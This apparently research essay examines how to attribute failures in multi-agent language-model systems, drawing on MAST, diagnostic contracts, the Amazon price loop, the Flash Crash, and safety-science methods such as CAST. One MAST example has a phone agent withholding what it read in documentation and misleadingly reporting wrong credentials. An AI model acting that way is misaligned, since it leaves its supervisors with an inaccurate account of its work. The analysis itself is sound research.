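A failed run is an interaction failure if it meets three conditions:

1. Every component did what its specification required.
2. The outside world behaved as those specifications assumed.
3. The system as a whole still violated what the task required.

A system of interacting agents can fail even when every component meets its specification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), an essay on human judgement in autonomous systems, concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Systems theorists who study accidents take a similar view.

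Three other kinds of failure can look like interaction failures. In a hidden component fault, one component breaks its specification and nobody notices, for example if the web agent drops three rows of the file and the log does not record it. A run can also contain several faults, as when one agent in the museum team used the wrong year and another the wrong town. Finally, the system may lack something it needs. Magentic-One's web surfer had no tool for jumping to the bottom of an article, and rearranging the agents would not have supplied one. In the number-format case, by contrast, each agent would have worked well with a different partner.

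Whether the first condition holds depends on how specifically each agent's duties are defined. If the coding agent's instructions also tell it to make sure the answer is correct, as many prompts do, the wrong count violates them and the failure becomes the coding agent's fault. Even without that instruction, an engineer could argue that a competent agent would have questioned a day with 1.2 passengers. A team can classify the failure without hindsight only if it wrote down each agent's specific duties before the run.

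### Whether "the design was at fault" renames a component

One could treat the design as an extra component whose specification is that the other parts must combine to do the task. Every interaction failure would then count as a fault in that component, so no failure would belong to the interaction alone.

But this specification only repeats the task requirement. The design also takes no action in the run, so a developer has no step to inspect or replay. Blaming the design is informative only when the developer also identifies something a person can change, such as the agents' number format, which nobody had decided on. This also helps a company assign the repair, which falls to the team that connected the agents.

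Sometimes nobody designed the combination at all.

### The price loop on Amazon

In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) recounts that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules of the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

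One round of this multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The recorded prices fit these rules closely. If profnath's price starts at $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's price after its first response and two further rounds is $3,536,674. Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57 on the second day. Eight more rounds from there bring the price within $40 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same peak and rounded versions of the same multipliers.

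Neither rule alone makes prices rise without limit. Against a rival with a fixed price of $40, profnath's program would charge $39.93 and stay there, while bordeebook's would charge $50.82. Undercutting a rival slightly is an ordinary way to sell a book. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy one from the other seller if an order came in, which would explain the markup. If so, both programs did what their owners wanted until each began setting its price from the other's.

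A counterfactual test identifies both rules as causes. The loop stops growing if bordeebook's markup is at most 0.17%, or if profnath undercuts by at least 21.3%. A price ceiling in either program would also stop it. The Shapley calculation would give each rule half the blame. However, the result of the counterfactual test depends on how large a change the investigator tries. If profnath undercut by 5%, prices would still grow by about 21% a round, and the investigator might wrongly clear profnath's rule.

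Changing a single step gives a misleading result. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, as its rule required. If both programs had kept running, the price would have returned to its peak after about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. If a replay corrected one price and stopped after a month, the correction would wrongly count as a successful repair.

One could still call both programs faulty because, as Eisen pointed out, neither had a built-in check for absurd prices. That is a fair criticism of the sellers, but neither program needed such a check in a market where at least one other seller set prices by hand.

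### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. According to CNNMoney's (2010) summary of the report, one large investor's automated selling had sparked the crash.

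That investor was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale seems to have been a hedge against losses on shares. The investor's selling program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold positions very briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading counted as volume, so it raised the number of contracts the program aimed to sell.

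On this account, the crash resembles the price loop. But within a day, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, objected that the investor's sales were legitimate and made up less than 5% of all sales during the steepest part of the fall. More than half of the investor's orders went through while prices were rising again.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared transaction records from the day of the crash with records from the three days before and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile by responding to the unusual selling pressure. Behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can therefore cause harm when other participants behave differently.

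CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote of the May 2010 flash crash that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, which is called spoofing. The CFTC held him significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing.

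Sarao's conduct makes the crash a poor example of a pure interaction failure, because at least one participant broke the rules. That does not show whether the crash would have happened without him, and nobody can rerun that afternoon's trading from 2:30 without his orders to find out. Prices steadied after the exchange halted trading for five seconds at 2:45, which suggests that a marketplace rule can interrupt such a spiral whichever trader started it.

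### What MAST counts as coordination

The best-known count of coordination failures among language-model agents comes from the MAST taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They began with more than 150 traces from five systems. Annotators noted every problem they saw, without a fixed list of categories, and grouped similar notes until further traces added nothing new.

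Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the resulting categories consistently. On the first five traces, their average kappa was only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions, split some categories and merged others, and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces. These scores measure consistency in judging whether a type of failure occurred anywhere in a run, which is easier to agree on than which step caused it. OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the remaining traces after its labels reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human ones.

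The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification, coordination between agents, and verification. Coordination accounted for 37% of the failures in the April 2025 version of the paper and about 32% in the October version. The April figure breaks down as follows.

| Coordination mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 14.0% |
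| An agent assumes something instead of asking | 11.7% |
| The conversation drifts from the task | 7.2% |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.3% |
| An agent withholds information | 1.7% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 0.2% |

These percentages do not estimate how common interaction failures are. The largest mode, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur in a system with one agent, and most of the others describe something an agent did wrong. Conversely, some interaction failures may be in the specification group, where the most common mode is repeating steps, at 17%. Cemri and colleagues attribute that repetition to rigid turn-taking rules.

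One of their examples shows why these cases are hard to sort. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones. MAST classifies this as withholding information. Whether the phone agent failed depends on whether its job included passing on what it learned from the documentation, or was only to try the login it received and report the result.

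Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of ChatDev, a simulated software company, while keeping the model and user requests the same. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. An extra check against the overall goal of the task raised it by 15.6 points. The system's design therefore affected the results independently of the model, though many failures remained. The gains do not show that the original failures came from interactions, because an extra check can also catch a single agent's mistake. The experiments used GPT-4o, so they don't show how much redesign would help current models.

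A failure mode can appear in a run without making it fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that investigate problems in computer systems, found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash, but also in 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 94% and 50%.

Other problems fit none of MAST's 14 modes well. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where teams of agents estimated probabilities, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view in one case. An annotator using MAST could label this a breakdown in communication. In another case, agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint, and no single mode matched. If each agent had been instructed to move towards the others, that failure could occur even though every agent behaved as specified.

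MAST also comes from systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private state and finds failures with no MAST equivalent, including a team's failure to discover a capability it has. Some MAST failure modes, such as an unexpected restart of a shared conversation, do not arise in such systems.

### Checking the shared rules

Before attributing a failure to an interaction, a developer has to check both the agents and the mechanisms that connect them. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) offers a way to check four "collective mechanisms", the shared rules for passing information around a team and acting on it.

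| Mechanism | Example of a violation | Record that can settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A report never reaches the agent that needs it | The input that agent actually received |
| Admission | Two copies of one report count as independent evidence | The admission decision and the origin of each report |
| State maintenance | An old value overwrites an accepted new one | The shared state before and after the update |
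| Action | The system does not carry out a correct decision | The submitted action and its receipt |

Han writes a diagnostic contract for each mechanism. The contract defines a violation and lists the records that can establish one. It then considers every complete run that could have produced the available records, and gives one of three verdicts:

- supported, if all of those runs violate the rule
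- ruled out, if none of them does
- unknown, if some do and others do not

Deleting a record can make more runs fit the evidence, but it cannot exclude any that already fit, including those that violated the rule. So a deletion can change a verdict from supported or ruled out to unknown, but never from supported to ruled out or the reverse. This holds only if the contract does not treat a missing record as evidence that an event did not happen.

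In Han's main example, a team chooses between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two reports support DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but both are copies of the same news story. Under the admission rule, the copies count once, so BETA wins by 4 to 3. If the admission step counts them separately, DELTA wins by 6 to 4.

To create cases with a known violation, Han recorded a run up to the step where a mechanism acts, then continued it from that point three times, once each with the rule intact, broken, and restored. The intact version serves as a placebo replay. The restored version checks that the system works again once the rule is back.

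Each team in the tests had three source agents, an agent that combined their reports and an agent that submitted the decision. Han ran 72 tasks on each of four agent frameworks, which gave 288 sets of three continuations, 72 for each mechanism.

In the BETA example, the admission step counted both copies, but the team still answered BETA because the agent combining the reports also had the rule in its instructions and discounted the second copy. This happened often, and the answer was still correct in 43 of the 72 cases with a broken admission rule. Of the 29 wrong cases, 24 hit the 1,000-token limit before giving an answer. With a much higher limit, 58 of the 72 answers were correct.

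None of the 216 runs with another broken mechanism succeeded, but Han designed those tests so that the violation made a correct answer impossible. The 72 admission cases also came from only 18 tasks, each run on four frameworks. They show that a correct answer can hide a violation, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

### What a diagnosing model can tell

Han then asked a DeepSeek model to identify the broken mechanism. It succeeded in 26% of the 288 broken runs when it saw only the agents' public messages and the final action, and in 63% when it also saw the frameworks' internal records. The extra records made every routing failure detectable, but the model still missed most admission and state failures. It rarely raised false alarms in 64 cases that resembled violations.

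When the model had exactly the records a contract required, it identified all 192 violations and raised no alarms in 192 sound cases. But when Han deleted the decisive records, the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the right answer was "unknown". Putting the contracts in the prompt reduced this to 53 of 533 cases. The comparison is weaker than these counts suggest, because the model returned usable answers for only 78% of the packages with this prompt, and most of the missing answers were for real violations. The result was inconclusive by the criteria Han had set in advance.

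The same prompt was less reliable on Co-STORM, a system that other researchers had built. Removing irrelevant records should never change a verdict. On Han's own benchmark it changed none of 287 verdicts, but on Co-STORM it changed 15 of 28. The model correctly answered "unknown" in all 28 Co-STORM cases where Han removed the decisive record. The 28 cases came from ten tasks that differed from those in the benchmark, so the size of the drop in reliability is uncertain.

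Existing traces may also be too sparse to check against the contracts. Han applied the contracts to 156 of TraceElephant's full multi-agent traces and could not establish a violation in any of them. Han could rule out a narrow kind of routing failure in nine traces, but could not settle any question in the other 147.

The study broke only one mechanism at a time and supplied the repair in advance. All the diagnosing models belonged to one family. Attaching a contract to an outside system required a person to read that system's code. The contracts also leave out agents' incentives.

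The contracts have a more basic limit with interaction failures. An admission step that counts copies twice is a faulty component, even though it is not an agent. But in the number-format example, every report arrived, no update went missing and the system submitted its decision correctly, so the contracts would find no violation even with complete records. That result would still help a developer, who could stop looking for a fault in the shared machinery and examine how the agents' instructions fit together.

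### What an attribution method should name

Qi and colleagues warn that tight coupling between agents hides the root cause of a failure. In the number-format run, though, a complete trace would show every step, and each step would comply with its agent's instructions. A method that has to return one step number would still pick one of these compliant steps.

Redrawing steps would not help either, because the agents would follow the same instructions each time. The task would seem too hard for the system. To tell whether it was, a developer has to change the instructions, first one at a time and then together.

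| | Script reads 1,200 as twelve hundred | Script reads 1.200 as twelve hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Web agent passes on 1.200 | 11, wrong | 14, right |
| Web agent converts it to 1,200 | 14, right | 11, wrong |

Changing either rule alone repairs the system, but changing both breaks it again, so two teams that each fixed their own agent at the same time would see no improvement.

The same four tests give different patterns for other kinds of failure. In this table, A and B are two components or rules, and each entry shows whether the run succeeds after the change.

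| Kind of failure | Change A only | Change B only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in A alone | yes | no | yes |
| Two faults, each enough to cause failure | no | no | yes |
| Two faults that cause failure only together | yes | yes | yes |
| Price loop | yes | yes | yes |
| Number formats | yes | yes | no |

The price loop has the same pattern as two faults that cause failure only together. Interventions show which changes would have prevented the failure, but not whether the original behaviour was a fault. The developer has to compare each component with its specification to determine that.

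Testing rules in this way takes many runs. A system with ten rules has 45 pairs, so testing the original system, each single change and each pair would take 56 versions, or 1,120 runs at 20 runs per version. A trace could shorten the list by showing which components exchange data, since two agents that never affect each other's inputs or environment are unlikely to cause a failure together.

The most useful output depends on the failure. For the number formats, it would be the pair of rules and a warning that only one should change. For the price loop, it would be the two pricing rules, their combined multiplier of 1.2684, and the fact that growth stops when the multiplier is 1 or less. Naming one seller would point to a possible repair but would not explain why the price rose. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price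 moved by more than 10% within five minutes. In such a case, an attribution could name the missing rule even though no participant was responsible for following it.

A method also needs to be able to answer "no single step", and this answer should be separate from "unknown". Answering "no single step" requires evidence that each component met its specification and that no correction to one step would have prevented the failure. If the log does not show which number format the script used, the method should answer "unknown".

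Researchers could build benchmarks that test these outputs on deliberately created failures. They could take two working versions of a system, one using dots as thousands separators throughout and the other using commas, and combine the web agent from the first with the coding agent from the second. They would know the cause in advance, neither agent would contain an injected error, and a method would earn full credit only for naming the mismatch.

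## The safety-science case against a single root cause

A step label cannot describe an interaction failure, because no component broke its rules. Many researchers who study accidents have a broader objection, and reject the search for a single root cause even when somebody clearly made a mistake. The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". The argument has four premises:

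1. An accident needs several conditions together. Each is necessary, and none is sufficient alone.
2. Causes have causes of their own, so investigators have to choose where to stop.
3. That choice reflects what the investigators were looking for and what they know about the outcome.
4. Once investigators name a culprit, the inquiry ends and the other conditions remain.

The critics conclude that investigators should explain how the conditions combined. Unlike accident investigators, developers of agents can restart a failed run and change something, so they can test some of the critics' premises.

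### Several conditions at once

According to Cook, hazardous systems have many layers of defence, such as backup equipment and training, which stop most small failures. A catastrophe happens when several small failures combine to get past every layer. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives the example of the car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a move to a different port had changed how the crew docked. People in separate departments had made these decisions, and none of them could see all the changes.

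An agent system can fail in the same way. Suppose the web agent in the passenger-count system downloads the wrong file in 10% of runs, and the checking agent misses 20% of wrong files:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The system fails in 2% of runs, and only when both errors occur. Halving either error rate would halve the failures, so there is no reason to fix the download error first just because it happens earlier in the run.

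The premise fits poorly when a system has few defences. Without a checking agent, the wrong download would be enough to cause the failure. Counting background conditions as causes, such as the website that offered the 2023 file, would make the premise true of every event, so it would not distinguish accidents from anything else. If only faults count, a developer can test the premise by replaying the run with each fault corrected separately. The premise holds if correcting either fault prevents the failure, and is false if each fault is enough to cause the failure on its own. It therefore describes many failures but does not hold as a general rule.

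### Other triggers and gradual drift

The critics also make a claim that seems to conflict with the first premise. Leveson discusses the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Cost cutting had shut down refrigeration, delayed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A worker then left out a protective disk while washing pipes. Leveson argues that if the worker had fitted the disk, something else would have triggered an accident, which would mean the missing disk was not necessary for one.

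The two claims are compatible if the disk was necessary for that night's leak but not for a leak of that kind. Developers can test whether a mistake was necessary for a particular failure by replaying the failed run, and whether other mistakes would take its place by running a repaired system on new tasks. For example, correcting the download might make 17 of 20 continuations succeed, while a new rule about years lowers the failure rate on new tasks only from 12% to 11%. Nobody could run Bhopal again, so Leveson's claim about other triggers remains a judgement.

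Rasmussen describes how organisations under pressure to cut costs drift towards the limit of safe operation through changes that each seem sensible. Suppose the developers notice that the checking agent rarely finds anything, and save money by showing it less of each file. It now misses 50% of wrong files, so the failure rate rises from 2% to 5%. In every failed run, before and after the change, the wrong download came first, so a method that selects the earliest decisive mistake would always identify the web agent, although that agent had not changed. Replaying the failures would not reveal the drift, because correcting either agent's error would make the run succeed in both periods. The developers would have to compare error rates over time.

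### Where the search stops

Leveson argues that the choice of a root cause depends on a stopping rule, because an investigator can always add earlier events. The investigator also chooses how to link the events. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R into the flight computer instead of ROZO and the plane turned towards the wrong radio beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the clearance to approach via Rozo led to the wrong entry. They include the crew's failure to check the entry, a chart and a computer that used different codes for the same beacon, the airline's training, and the lack of an international standard. She considers each one logically sufficient to explain the sequence.

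Papers on failure attribution also use stopping rules, which set how far back to trace a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stops at the earliest decisive step, following the benchmark's convention, and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) calls that step the "root cause". Chen and colleagues may stop at a later step, where a verifier missed the mistake. None of these rules extends the search back past the first step to the person who wrote the verifier's instructions.

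Replay might show that correcting the download, correcting the check and rewriting the checking agent's instructions each rescue the run, and how often. It cannot determine which of the three faults to call the root cause, so that choice remains and this premise still holds.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, adds that what investigators look for determines what they find. Rasmussen points out that people at work almost never follow every rule to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will therefore find one. A judge looking for a broken instruction in a long trace may also find one, since verification errors occur in successful agent runs too.

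Some investigators also benefit from ending the search at a particular cause. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) write in *The problem with root cause analysis* that hospital teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out problems the hospital cannot or does not want to fix. Rules for AI incidents could allow this too. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis, but the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

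### Knowing how it ended

Dekker points out in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that people who investigate an accident know more about it than the people caught up in it did. Cook adds that knowing the outcome makes warning signs seem more noticeable than they were. Anyone who knows that the passenger count was wrong will spot the "2023" in the file name, which for the checking agent was four characters in a longer input.

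Attribution methods often build in hindsight by giving the judge the correct answer. This can help the judge find where the run went wrong, but it is a poor guide to what the agent could have noticed. A better test is to replay the agent's original input. Suppose a checking agent missed a wrong year, and a developer gives it the same input 20 times. If it catches the error in 15 of them, the miss was probably bad luck. If it catches the error only once, the developer should look at the instructions or the input. Accident investigators have to infer what a pilot saw, but a full trace contains the agent's exact input. Developers can therefore largely correct for hindsight bias if they recorded the inputs and use them.

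### When a named culprit ends the inquiry

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room, that an assistant had brought the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

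One case cannot show how often this happens. But Peerally and colleagues also cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the actions their investigations recommend, and that investigators tend to choose weak measures, such as reminders, over redesigning equipment. The developer of an agent system can make a similar mistake by adding "check the year" to a prompt and investigating no further. A successful replay may even encourage this, because it looks like proof that the problem is solved. The premise therefore still holds when developers test attributions by replay, although it concerns what people do after an attribution, and better habits could prevent the problem.

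*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a correct automated diagnosis can leave out. The study covers 5,000 runs in which language-model agents diagnosed faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up a large online application. The researchers tested nine agent frameworks, one of them with two different models, on 500 incidents. For each incident, they mapped how the fault spread from one service to the next, then checked whether the agent had named the faulty service and how well its own map matched theirs.

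The reported links between services were scored with F1. If a fault spread along three links and the agent reported three, two of them correct, the score would be 0.67. No configuration averaged above 0.67, even on incidents where it had named the right service. Changing the model in one framework from Qwen3.5-plus to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of correct verdicts from 79.2% to 90.0%, but raised the link score for correctly diagnosed incidents only from 0.66 to 0.67.

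The missing links matter for repair because engineers who restart the faulty service may overlook another service that still holds bad data. Similarly, replacing the 2023 passenger file would not correct figures that an agent had already saved to shared memory. However, the study is not evidence against root causes as such, because researchers injected the fault in each incident, which gave it a known starting point. The agents also reported their maps in a final summary, which may have left out links they had found.

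Asking for a fuller account doesn't necessarily make the verdict worse. When one framework's diagnoses were wrong, the agent had failed to test the link it claimed between two services in 54% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% with Qwen. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that pushes agents to ground their claims in evidence and verify them. It raised the share of correct verdicts by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

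### Tight coupling and extra safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises it, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that adding safety devices makes such systems even more complex. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

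Agents that delegate to one another can have both properties. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that delegation leaves less time between a failure and its consequences, and that some behaviours of a group of agents are hard to attribute to any one agent. An agent added to check answers can also do harm, for example by rejecting correct ones.

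Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy but think he was too pessimistic, because engineers can also reduce coupling. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. An agent system could similarly hold every refund or email until ordinary code had checked it. This would give the team time to catch an error without adding another agent. It would also slow the system, so a team might prefer not to do it.

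### What a CAST account would contain

Leveson's alternative to chains of events is STAMP, a model that treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations, issue actions and receive feedback, and accidents happen when this control is inadequate. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the model to look for hazards in advance, and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) uses it to investigate an accident afterwards.

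An analyst using STPA defines the losses to avoid, maps the controllers and asks how each control action could be unsafe. A controller can fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. For instance, the checking agent might skip its check, approve a bad file, approve before the script has finished, or stop reading after ten rows. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same steps to study loss of control over AI systems.

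*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool built around a language model. The controllers are the model, a validator, a voting program, an export gate and the on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report released with unresolved validation errors. An attribution method could not select the unlogged call, because the trace would have no step for it. If such a tool later failed, investigators could reuse the map of controllers for a CAST analysis, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests for frontier AI in general.

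MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* works through the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191, which took off from a runway that was too short. The aircraft was working properly, but the crew had taxied to runway 26 believing they were on runway 22. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the airport had faxed the airline a notice, which the airline left out of the crew's flight papers. The controller, working alone and short of sleep, cleared the plane for take-off without confirming where it was. The analysis also covers the airline, the airport, the chart publisher and the regulator. For each, it lists the responsibilities, the unsafe actions, the mistaken beliefs and the context that made the actions seem reasonable.

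A CAST-style account of the passenger-count failure might look like this, with some invented findings added to the trace:

| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Information and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Fetch the requested data | Downloaded the 2023 file and reported that the March counts were ready | The website labelled the link "March", without a year |
| Orchestrator | Pass on the user's requirements | Requested the count without repeating the year | The web agent's report did not mention a year |
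| Checking agent | Approve only suitable data | Approved the file | Its instructions required one row per day, and March has 31 days every year |
| Development team | Give the checking agent adequate rules | Removed a comparison of dates to save money | The comparison had found no errors in 300 runs |

The usual label for this failure is "web agent, step 2". The CAST account also explains why each action seemed reasonable and what feedback was missing. No agent had to state which period its data covered, so one possible repair is to require every report to include it. A developer can test several of these findings by replay, for example by adding the year to the checking agent's instructions and restarting at step 5. To test the team's decision, the developers would have to restore the date comparison and measure the failure rate over many runs.

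CAST has weaknesses too. Its analysts add controllers until they have explained the inadequate controls, so they also have to decide when an explanation is good enough. For example, the table could have gone on to include the website's designers or the manager who set the budget. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI, and warns that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed analysis.

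### Starting a repair and counting over many runs

Developers can fairly reply that they need somewhere to start. Wang and colleagues, who developed DCFA, justify searching for the decisive error by arguing that it is the most actionable point for repair. The critics' argument allows this, because a team can start at one step without believing that the step explains the failure. But the best place for a repair may not be the earliest decisive error, so developers could rank possible changes by cost and by how much each lowers the failure rate on new tasks.

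Counting failures across many runs can also reveal conditions that an investigator would miss when examining one run, and Peerally and colleagues recommend pooling hospital incidents for this reason. Suppose that file names without a year raise the failure rate from 10% to 15%. Only about a third of the failures with such names would be due to them, so an investigator could examine several of these runs and reasonably blame something else each time. A team would need roughly 680 runs with such names and 680 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital may never see that many comparable operations, but an agent system can complete that many runs in a day.

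A tally of step labels would show how often the web agent was at fault but would not cover file names, so the team would have to record the names in every run, including the successful ones. It could also run the same tasks with both kinds of file name to rule out differences between tasks.
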